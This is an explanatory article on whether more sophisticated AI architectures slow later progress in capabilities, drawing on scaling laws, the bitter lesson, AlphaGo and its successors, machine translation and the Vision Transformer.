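# Whether more sophisticated AI architectures slow later progress in capabilities

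## Architectures, scaling and how progress is measured

An AI model's architecture is its fixed design, meaning its components and how information flows between them. Some architectures repeat one simple block many times, while others have many specialised parts or carry knowledge about their task from the start. Writers who forecast AI disagree about how the more elaborate designs affect the pace of progress. Some hold that a clever design helps at first but later limits the gains from more computing power, or makes the system harder to improve. Others hold that a better design increases the gains from every later addition of computing power. Both views are about the speed of AI progress, which researchers measure in several ways that can give different results.

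### The parts of an AI system

A working AI system has five ingredients. Hardware is the chips that do the arithmetic. The total arithmetic used to train a model is its training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Data is the text, images or recordings the model learns from. The architecture determines which calculations the model performs and in what order, but not the values of the model's many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The training recipe is the procedure that sets those numbers. The harness is ordinary software that calls the finished model repeatedly and manages its tools and memory.

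*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives the standard account of how neural networks are trained. A loss function measures the discrepancy between the network's output and the output its designers want, and the training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

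Architecture and recipe are easy to confuse, partly because researchers often measure them together. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use the word "algorithm" for both. But a recipe can improve while the architecture stays the same. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about five times larger and only double the data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues reversed much of that advice, estimating that model and data should each grow about threefold (summarised in *Fast and Simplex*, 2025). Developers who followed the new advice got better models from the same architecture.

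### Four architectures

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a summary forward from each step to the next. In training, the error signal has to travel back through all those steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, analysed how this can make the signal vanish. The activation function conventionally used in these networks has a slope of at most 0.25, so with a connection weight of 1 the signal shrinks at least fourfold per step, and after ten steps less than a millionth of it remains. They proposed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which has a memory cell whose connection to itself keeps a fixed weight of 1, so the error passes back through the cell undiminished. A trainable input gate controls what enters the cell, and a trainable output gate controls what leaves it. The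 standard version also has a forget gate, which lets the cell reset itself. The original design lacked this gate, as Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recount in *LSTM*.

Convolutional networks are designed for images. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the picture, and units at different positions share the same weights, so a network that has learned to detect a pen stroke in one corner can detect it anywhere else. LeCun and colleagues describe this as building knowledge about two-dimensional shapes into the architecture. Knowledge that the designers supply and the model does not have to learn is a built-in assumption, which researchers often call an "inductive bias".

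Most current language models are based on the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture, which removed recurrence and convolution and kept attention, a mechanism that earlier systems had mostly added to recurrent networks. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights. Several of these attention "heads" run in parallel, and a small ordinary network then processes each position separately. Attention connects any two positions in one step, however long the text, and in training the hardware can process all positions at once, whereas a recurrent network must process them in order. However, the computation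 in an attention layer grows with the square of the text's length. The paper presented the transformer as a simple architecture, and it was simpler than the systems it replaced.

A mixture of experts increases the number of parameters without a matching increase in computation. It replaces one subnetwork with many parallel ones, the experts, and a small gating network selects a few of them for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) compared models that all used four experts per token and did about the same amount of arithmetic. The model with 4,096 experts to choose from had a 24% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than a baseline with only four experts, all always active. That is equivalent to a loss about 0.27 lower. Because the gating network kept selecting the same few experts, the researchers had to add penalty terms to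 spread the work. They placed their experts between LSTM layers and developers now put them in transformers, so a mixture of experts is better thought of as a component than as a rival to the other three.

### The scaling law

When researchers train the same architecture at several sizes, the loss tends to fall along a regular curve. A formula that they fit to such a curve is a scaling law. The basic one is

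L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the level that no amount of compute can get below. Text is never wholly predictable, and *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) accordingly identifies E with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that remains for even a perfect predictor. It is a property of the data, so in principle a new architecture leaves it alone. The constant A sets how much reducible loss sits on top of that floor. The scaling exponent α sets how steeply the reducible part falls as compute grows.

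Typical exponents are small. For a modern transformer on web text, Gundlach and colleagues fit α = 0.093 and E = 1.9. With this exponent, ten times more compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly 1,700 times more compute.

The best-known success in extrapolating such a curve is GPT-4. As *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts, OpenAI fitted a law of this form to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted its final loss on a body of internal code. But no theorem guarantees that the slope stays the same beyond the fitted range, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating the formula as a local empirical model. The fitted exponent also depends on whether the law includes a floor. Kaplan and colleagues used a law without one and got an exponent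 of about 0.054 for compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six language models of different sizes with and without the floor term E, and the exponent for model size changed by nearly a factor of two. Exponents from two papers are therefore comparable only if both handled the floor in the same way.

A new design can change A or α, and which one it changes matters a great deal here. In an invented example, the old design has E = 2, A = 1 and α = 0.1, with compute measured in multiples of a starting budget. One new design lowers A to 0.8. Another keeps A at 1 and raises α to 0.15.

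| Compute | Loss, old design | Loss, lower A | Loss, higher α | Compute saved by lower A | Compute saved by higher α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 9.3× | 1× |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 9.3× | 10× |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 2.13 | 9.3× | 100× |

The last two columns give the factor by which each new design cuts the compute needed to reach the loss in the "old design" column. In the second row, for instance, the old design needs 1,000 units to reach 2.50 and the design with the higher exponent needs 100. Lowering A is a one-time gain. It cuts the compute needed 9.3-fold at every scale, but each further tenfold increase in compute still removes about 21% of the reducible loss, as before. Raising α increases that share to about 29%. At the starting budget, the higher exponent saves no compute, so a laboratory that compared the two new designs there would choose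 the one with the lower A. The two curves cross when the budget has grown about 87-fold, and beyond that point the design with the higher exponent is better.

### Compute-equivalent gain and software progress

The savings in the last two columns are compute-equivalent gains, meaning how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) credits the concept to Davidson and colleagues. The measure puts improvements in architecture and in recipe on the same scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the single number can mislead, because it holds only at one amount of compute. They instead define a function f such that if the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C). In the example, f is constant for the lower A but grows with C for the higher α, which makes the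 change in α a scale-dependent improvement.

Software progress applies the same idea over time. It is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, thanks to better algorithms or data. An essay from the research organisation Epoch AI collects published estimates, whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is around tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, which is very wide for a quantity that so many forecasts depend on. The essay also argues that better data may account for most of the gain, so even a reliable figure for software progress would not measure how much architecture contributes.

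Researchers often multiply physical training compute by the gain from software and call the product effective compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) divided the growth in effective compute between these two sources. They found what they call weak evidence that physical compute had contributed more than algorithms to improvements in language models since 2014.

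Scale-dependent improvements make yearly estimates of software progress hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Suppose a laboratory adopts the higher-α design from the table and then only buys more hardware. Its measured gain over the old design rises from 10-fold to 100-fold without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues work through a realistic version, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows at the historical pace. The compute-equivalent gain of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, which has a smaller exponent than the transformer in their experiments, but stays at twofold, with zero growth, when measured against an ordinary transformer.

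### Levels and rates

A capability level is what AI systems can do at a given date, and a rate of progress is how fast that level changes. In the table, the design with the lower A performs best at the starting budget, but its return on further compute is no better than the old design's. An architecture that improves today's results may leave the rate of progress unchanged or lower it.

Loss is only a proxy for capability. Forecasters care about how well models perform tasks, which they usually measure with benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems. Epoch AI notes that models reach the top of a benchmark's scale too soon for long-run comparison, and that developers can tune a model to a test without making it much more useful elsewhere. With either measure, the rate of progress is commonly calculated per year, per unit of compute or per unit of research effort.

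Annual progress depends on both how much compute developers add and how much each addition reduces loss. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, by the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use. With an exponent of 0.093, that growth alone removes about 12% of the reducible loss each year. Suppose the field moves to an architecture with an exponent of 0.08 and compute starts to grow tenfold a year. Progress per unit of compute falls, because a tenfold increase removes 17% of the reducible loss instead of 19%. Annual progress still rises from 12% to 17% because compute is growing faster, so someone who looked only at the annual rate would wrongly credit the new architecture.

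Research effort is the work of the people, and increasingly the AI systems, that look for improvements. The usual measure of its return, described by Epoch AI, is an exponent r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. For example, if cumulative effort doubles in one year and efficiency triples, r is about 1.6. If efficiency quadruples the next year but cumulative effort grows eightfold, r falls to about 0.67. Efficiency grows faster in the second year, even though the return on research effort is lower.

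The return on compute and the return on research can also diverge. If a design has a higher scaling exponent but takes twice as many engineers to modify safely, a laboratory with plenty of chips but few engineers may progress more slowly. A laboratory with many engineers but few chips may see no benefit from the higher exponent until it can afford a larger training run.

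## What the claim says, and what "sophisticated" can mean

The plainest statement of the slowdown claim comes from a short story, Edouard Harris's *AI takeoff story* (2021), published on the forum LessWrong. In the story, companies train larger and larger models until the world ends. Harris writes in the prologue that, in the story's universe, the simplest architectures perform best at scale, and past a certain point "clever model-building was just slowing down progress". This is a fictional premise, and Harris offers no experiment or data to support it.

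The premise is that every architecture has a maximum capability, and that how close a trained model gets to it depends on the size and diversity of its data and on its training compute. In this account, more parameters or a simpler architecture will raise the maximum. The groups that accept this first gain an early edge, and leading projects cut back their work on architecture in favour of huge datasets and abundant compute.

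Harris's own view is clearer in the comments under the story. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that even if scale mattered most, complex, "fiddly" architectures would still help, though much less than more compute. Harris agreed that "complex architectures do worse" was too crude. But he doubted that elaborate human designs would beat the simplest ones at scale, because he thought people were not smart enough to choose the right assumptions to build in. He expected future AI systems to choose better. So they disagreed about whether the benefit of elaborate human designs stays small but positive as compute grows, or eventually turns negative.

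Someone can believe in scaling without accepting Harris's answer. In "The Scaling Hypothesis", quoted in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes that larger networks will show more sophisticated behaviour once developers have a scalable architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly. The hypothesis requires only such an architecture, so an elaborate design would do, provided that it scales.

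### Four senses of "sophisticated"

In Harris's universe, more parameters raise a model's potential and more sophistication lowers it, so he cannot mean "large" by "sophisticated." His reply to Kokotajlo suggests that he means built-in assumptions. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* uses the word differently. It says that children learn by processes "far more sophisticated" than AI training and from a tiny fraction of the data. On that view, sophistication makes up for a lack of scale, which is nearly the reverse of Harris's intuition.

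A "sophisticated" architecture may be one with stronger built-in assumptions, more parts, parts that depend more on one another, or a longer description. An architecture often has some of these properties without the others.

Convolution separates the first two most clearly. Suppose a layer turns a picture of 28 by 28 pixels into a grid of the same size. If every output has its own connection to every pixel, the layer has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A convolution that applies the same weights to every patch of 5 by 5 pixels has only 25 weights. The fully connected layer can reproduce the convolution if most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat the same 25 values, but the convolution cannot reproduce the fully connected layer in general. The convolution therefore builds in a much stronger assumption about pictures, even though it has far fewer parts and its description is only slightly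 longer.

Every architecture makes assumptions, so "fewer assumptions" can only describe one design relative to another. Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* explains that engineers must choose a network's depth, width and pattern of connections, and that they have rules of thumb for matching these to the task. The Poggio Lab at MIT argues in a blog post that deep networks suit problems that break down into steps, each of which depends on only a few earlier results. It also argues that without structure of that kind, no finite learner could generalise beyond its training data.

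Whether the LSTM or the transformer is more sophisticated also depends on the sense of the word. An LSTM must fit everything it will need from earlier text into a memory of fixed size, which is a strong assumption about sequences. A transformer has no such bottleneck, and its attention mechanism doesn't account for word order until the designers add information about position. But the transformer has more parts. If both layers represent each token with d numbers, the standard LSTM layer has four sets of weights (three for the gates and one for the new content), each of which turns 2d inputs into d outputs, for a total of 8d² weights, ignoring small correction terms. The usual transformer layer has 12d² weights, with 4d² in its attention mechanism and 8d² in the small network that follows.

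Interdependence is harder to count. Each gate in an LSTM takes as input the previous step's output, which depends on all the gates, so changing one gate soon affects the others. In a transformer, each attention layer and each small network adds its result to a running list of numbers for each token. Engineers can often replace one of these components with a different kind without changing the rest, which is how they added mixtures of experts to transformers.

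GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are both transformers, but they differ greatly in size and detail. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, repeats one block 48 times and has about 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion, roughly 450 times as many. It uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because in most layers a gating network picks eight of 256 experts. The experts, the gating network and the method for spreading work among them have to be tuned together, so DeepSeek-V3 probably has the more interdependent design. Its description is also longer, but by far less than a factor of 450, because most of the extra parameters are in experts with identical designs. The added machinery mostly saves computation and memory, and DeepSeek-V3's design contains hardly any more knowledge about language than GPT-2's did.

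| Pair | Stronger assumptions | More parts | More interdependent | Longer description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM layer and transformer layer | LSTM | Transformer | LSTM | Transformer |
| Convolution and fully connected layer | Convolution | Fully connected | No clear difference | Convolution, slightly |
| GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 | Little difference | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |

Only the column on the number of parts is based on counting. The other entries are judgements, and choosing a different comparison can reverse them. For example, a transformer layer takes longer to describe than a bare LSTM layer, but the transformer was simpler than the recurrent systems with attention that it replaced.

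Whether a result supports the slowdown claim can depend on what "sophisticated" means. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer has a larger scaling exponent than the LSTM, so it gained more from compute. If "sophisticated" means having more parts, the transformer is the more sophisticated design, and the result counts against the claim. If it means having stronger assumptions, the LSTM is more sophisticated and gained less, as Harris would expect.

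### Hanson's proposal for a measure

In *AI Architecture*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes an uninformed Bayesian prior over all possible AI designs, which would assign each design a probability without using any knowledge of which designs work. Researchers would record this probability for each new AI system, along with other facts about it, and use the data to forecast how fast architectures improve and how lumpy the improvements are. Hanson has long been interested in lumpiness, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he asks for examples of single innovations that made a big difference to performance. He does not offer the probabilities as a test of the slowdown claim, but they could help researchers check whether improbable designs improved more slowly afterwards.

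Hanson does not specify the prior. In the simplest version, a designer specifies an architecture by making k independent choices, each among m equally likely options, so the architecture has probability m^(−k). Its score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, which is k·log₂ m bits. With eight options per choice, a design with 10 choices scores 30 bits and one with 20 choices scores 60 bits, which makes the second about a billion times less probable. This score measures description length, so it would largely miss the strong assumption in a convolution and would not reflect interdependence at all.

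The score also depends on the vocabulary. In a language of 32 equally likely words, each worth 5 bits, an LSTM layer might take 40 words to describe and a transformer layer 50, for scores of 200 and 250 bits. Adding the word "attention", which replaces 30 of the transformer's 50 words, raises the value of each word slightly, to about 5.04 bits. The LSTM then scores 202 bits and the transformer 106, so the ranking flips although neither design has changed. Real programming libraries have grown this way, adding ready-made commands for designs that proved useful, so a prior based on today's vocabulary would make past winners look simple. A theorem about description length guarantees that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of any design's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can easily exceed the difference between two architectures.

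Someone would also have to decide what to score. Hanson suggested a similar prior over "parameter settings", and a commenter objected that the weights differ each time a network is trained. Hanson answered that he meant the high-level settings that define the learning process. Many of those belong to the training recipe, so a score that included them would measure more than architecture.

### Five versions of the claim

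Harris's prologue contains one claim about the limits of a design and another about how researchers spend their time. The wider debate includes at least three more, and evidence against one version may not count against the others.

Harris's remark about maximum capability is the claim that built-in knowledge lowers the ceiling. Rich Sutton's essay on the "bitter lesson", which *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) quotes, is its best-known source. If an assumption is partly wrong, no amount of compute will fix the error, and the scaling law gains a second floor, B:

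L = E + B + A·C^(−α)

A limit on capability therefore means a value below which the loss cannot fall. This version of the claim would be weakened if a design with strong assumptions kept the same compute-equivalent gain over a less constrained one up to the largest feasible compute budgets.

Elaborate designs might instead gain less from added compute because their scaling exponent is smaller. Their loss would still fall towards E, but more slowly. Researchers could refute this by training an elaborate and a plain design at many sizes, on the same data and with equally good tuning, and finding that the elaborate one had an equal or larger exponent.

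A lower ceiling and a smaller exponent can be hard to tell apart over a wide range of compute. Take the plain design from the earlier example, with a loss of 2 + C^(−0.1), and two elaborate designs. One has a lower ceiling and follows 2.1 + 0.6·C^(−0.1), and the other has a smaller exponent and follows 2 + 0.7·C^(−0.08). Both start at 2.70, compared with 3.00 for the plain design, and they stay within 0.01 of each other while compute grows a thousandfold. The plain design overtakes the one with the lower ceiling when compute has grown about a million-fold, and the one with the smaller exponent at about 56 million-fold. An experiment that covered only the first thousandfold would show both elaborate designs ahead and give little sign that either would later fall behind.

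The claim is that interdependence between components slows progress per unit of research effort. If changing one component forces changes to three others, engineers must get four things right to see any gain. This could happen even in a system with an excellent scaling exponent. Evidence against the claim would be a field that kept adding tightly linked parts while each doubling of cumulative research effort still raised efficiency by as much as before.

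Another version of the claim attributes the slowdown to the tools and habits that develop around a design. Chips, software libraries and engineers' habits all adapt to the architecture in use, and a rival has to be good enough to justify replacing them. Even a very simple architecture could have this effect, so it supports the slowdown claim only if elaborate designs need more specialised tools. If developers regularly switched to better designs soon after these appeared, the difficulty of switching could not be slowing progress much. Hanson observes that AI developers "repeatedly start over with new architectures" instead of building on old ones, which is some evidence against this version. The evidence is weaker for the present, since developers in earlier decades probably had less specialised equipment to abandon.

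Finally, work on design may displace work on scale. This is the most natural reading of Harris's line about clever model-building, and it can be true even when the clever design works. If a laboratory spends a year's budget on an architecture that halves the compute it needs, but could have tripled its compute with the same money, it has made less progress than it could have. Kokotajlo's position, that fiddly architectures help but only a little, fits this version and contradicts Harris's claim about ceilings. The case for displacement would be weaker if laboratories that put more into design expanded their compute just as fast as the others, or if money spent on design produced at least as much progress as money spent on chips.

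### Slowdowns with other causes

Progress can also slow for reasons unrelated to architecture. In Harris's story, a global chip shortage makes large training runs more expensive and holds the field back for about a year. Developers can also run short of money, electricity or good text. Even when compute grows steadily, a scaling law with a fixed exponent gives smaller and smaller gains. In the plain design above, each thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss half as much as the previous one did. This looks like a slowdown when loss is plotted against the logarithm of compute, and it happens with any architecture whose loss follows such a law.

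A falling rate of progress is therefore not enough to support any of the five versions. The versions about ceilings, exponents and interdependence are supported only if progress slows more with elaborate designs than with plain ones that have the same data and budgets. The version about tools is supported only if developers know of a better design and don't use it, and the version about displacement only if laboratories that concentrated on design have fallen behind similar ones that concentrated on scale.

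## Built-in human knowledge: does it help now and limit progress later?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods using computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". He bases this on four historical observations: researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems; this always helps in the short term; in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress"; and the breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

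### What Sutton's examples support

The argument depends on computation getting cheaper. Sutton writes that researchers tend to plan as if their compute were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes, and he thinks the built-in knowledge then hinders progress. He gives three reasons, which support different versions of the slowdown claim. The first is that methods relying on built-in knowledge eventually plateau, which amounts to a ceiling. The second is that human knowledge complicates a method and makes it less able to use extra compute, which suggests a smaller scaling exponent. The third is displacement, because time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other.

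His examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997 a program beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by searching a huge number of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and other hand-designed features, but have since abandoned those programs.

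These histories show that researchers built in knowledge and that the systems that replaced theirs used much more computation. They don't show that the knowledge always helped at first, because Sutton gives no measurements of the same system with and without it. They also don't show that the older methods plateaued, because a field will abandon a method that is still improving if a rival improves faster.

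The chess example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, combined massive search with a good deal of human chess knowledge. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) points out that Deep Blue judged positions with a handcrafted evaluation function.

### AlphaGo

Go is the best case to study because DeepMind built several versions of one program, with less and less human knowledge, and measured what some of the parts contributed. The original AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It had separate neural networks for suggesting moves (the policy network) and estimating who would win (the value network). The policy network learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing against itself. Both networks received the board as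 a stack of 48 or 49 grids. Some grids recorded the stones and recent moves, while others held facts the programmers had chosen to compute, such as how many stones a move would capture.

AlphaGo then searched ahead through promising moves. It judged each position it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast game played to the end. It chose the moves in a rollout using hand-designed patterns whose weights came from human games.

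All this knowledge helped AlphaGo. A version whose policy network saw only the stones and recent moves won 34% of its games against the full version, a gap of about 115 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games. Rollouts helped much more, raising AlphaGo's rating from 2,177 to 2,890. Sutton was right, at least for this one program, that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

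One piece of built-in knowledge had already turned out to be harmful. A Go position is worth the same when the board is rotated or reflected, and earlier researchers had built this symmetry into their convolutional layers. Silver and colleagues write that this may help small networks but hurts larger ones, because it stops units in the network from detecting specific asymmetric patterns. AlphaGo instead evaluated positions in different orientations and averaged the results. This is close to what Harris expected of elaborate human designs at scale. The assumption was true, since the rules of Go are symmetric, but imposing it on every layer caused harm. The paper gives no figures for the size of the effect.

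### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, computed features or rollouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it started from random weights and played only against itself. A single network takes in the stones and recent board positions and outputs both a list of move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the winner, v. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, which give a better list of move probabilities, π. The finished game supplies the actual winner, z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

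(z − v)² − Σ π·ln p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the real result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those the search found. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. It played on four of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48, but training it took much more computation. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move, or about 12 years of continuous play if a game lasts 200 moves. This fits Sutton's account well, because the program replaced human knowledge with an enormous amount of computation.

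DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds a move.

| Program | Human games and hand-made features | Networks | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Two, convolutional | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Two, convolutional | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | One, residual | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | One, residual | 5,185 |

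AlphaGo Master is the most informative row because it had the same architecture, learning algorithm and basic search method as AlphaGo Zero, but kept the hand-made features and rollouts and began by learning from human games. It was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was only 327 points stronger than Master. So more than three-quarters of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee was possible without giving up human knowledge. The last 327 points still mattered, as AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but some of them may come from a longer training run.

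Silver and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from architecture by training four networks on the same set of self-play games. They used either AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional design or a residual one, in which each block adds its result to its input, and either separate or combined policy and value networks. The residual design added over 600 points, and combining the networks added about 600 more. The residual network was also much deeper, with 39 convolutional layers in its main stack against 12, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the better design from that of the extra computation. Even so, the better architecture clearly contributed a large part of the gain.

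The same paper has the clearest evidence for a plateau. The researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to imitate human players. It was stronger than the self-taught player at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. Because the architecture was identical and the human knowledge came from the data, the result provides little evidence about whether elaborate architectures limit how good a system can become.

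AlphaGo Zero also kept more knowledge than the paper's title suggests. It used the rules of Go to simulate moves, its convolutional layers matched the grid of the board, and its training data included rotated and reflected positions. Giving up the rest had a drawback. Only late in training did AlphaGo Zero learn to handle ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn them early, and the original AlphaGo received a computed ladder feature. Ladders remained difficult enough that *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation of DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, released a test suite for them.

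### AlphaZero and MuZero

Chess programs of the time were tuned so closely to chess that adapting them to other problems took a lot of work. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero as an alternative in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaGo Zero had also trained on rotated and reflected positions, but AlphaZero did not, because chess lacks that symmetry. After four hours of training, with 5,000 TPUs generating games, it was stronger than the chess program Stockfish. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. At Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40.

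In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their hand-engineered search, and they later removed the handwritten evaluation of positions. Stockfish has since won most of the leading computer chess championships. Learned evaluation replaced human chess knowledge, as Sutton would predict, but a search that people had refined for chess over many years remained competitive with the more general design.

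MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, no longer needed the rules for its search because it learned its own model of what happens after each move. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. Three learned functions represent the current position, predict the effect of a move, and evaluate the result. MuZero makes fewer assumptions than AlphaZero but has more parts, and those extra parts let it work on a wider range of problems.

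### Does the lesson apply to language models?

Sutton is less sure than many of his readers that large language models confirm his essay. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. Earlier that year, he and David Silver, the lead author on AlphaGo, had argued that training on human data was approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and programming.

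On this view, a model that only predicts human text is like the Go network that only imitated human players. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which makes them more like AlphaGo Master. Master was weaker than AlphaGo Zero but still beat top professionals 60–0. So even if human data does limit a model, that limit could be far above human ability.

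Sutton's objection also concerns data, so it applies to simple transformers as much as to elaborate ones. Go was an unusually favorable case because it has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far the lesson extends beyond problems that resemble search and learning, and we can't tell from Sutton's examples or the Go results.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

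AlphaGo Zero also revived an older argument between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects AI capabilities to rise very quickly at some point. Hanson had doubted that architecture mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and the many specialised components that different companies would build. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence against Hanson, because it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human, and Yudkowsky attributed this to DeepMind improving and simplifying the architecture.

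Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple general tool, like sorting algorithms and linear regression. Architecture can matter a lot for such a tool, he argued, but people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, where the many details matter more than the overall architecture. In his view, AlphaGo Zero therefore did not show that a few simple tools would ever be enough for the whole economy.

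The ablation supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point, since a better network design added hundreds of Elo points. However, DeepMind had borrowed the residual design from image recognition, which is closer to Hanson's view that AI projects share components. A single game could not settle their disagreement about breadth. The human brain might be more informative. Yudkowsky argues that humans have an important architectural advantage over chimpanzees, whereas Hanson sees a one-time gain that let people accumulate culture. Hanson has since told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his mind.

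If Hanson is right, general systems need complicated designs, and a field that avoided them would stall. The evidence has shifted somewhat towards Yudkowsky's view since 2017, because language models now handle translation, programming and conversation with one repeated block rather than a separate module for each.

### Machine translation

Until about 2016, most large translation services used phrase-based systems, which looked up short phrases in a table of translations learned from bilingual text. A reordering model then scored the order of the phrases, a separate language model scored the fluency of the result, and engineers tuned the weights that combined these scores. Neural translation replaced these parts with a network trained end to end. When Google switched in 2016, human ratings on a set of simple sentences implied that the neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than the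 phrase-based one.

In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles compared the two approaches on different amounts of English–Spanish text. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Training text, in English words | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 386 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The phrase-based system did much better than the neural system when trained on little text, but worse when trained on a lot. It was still improving between the second and third rows, where it gained 3.7 points and the neural system gained 5.4. This suggests that it benefited less from additional data, rather than that it had reached a limit. Other researchers later tuned neural systems for small datasets, which let them overtake phrase-based systems with much less text, so some of the neural system's early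 deficit came from how it was trained.

### Convolution and the Vision Transformer

Vision is a harder case for Sutton. He counts it as support for his argument, but he also mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, which is built-in knowledge. In 2012 a convolutional network cut the error rate in the ImageNet image-labelling competition to about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Convolutional networks then led the field for most of a decade, so it is hard to argue that they slowed it down.

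In 2020 a Google team tested an image model without convolution, called the Vision Transformer. It cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It has to learn almost everything else about the layout of a picture. When the team trained it on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When the team first trained it on about 300 million images, the largest version labelled 88.6% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. A leading convolutional network trained on the same large collection scored 87.5% and needed about four times as much compute.

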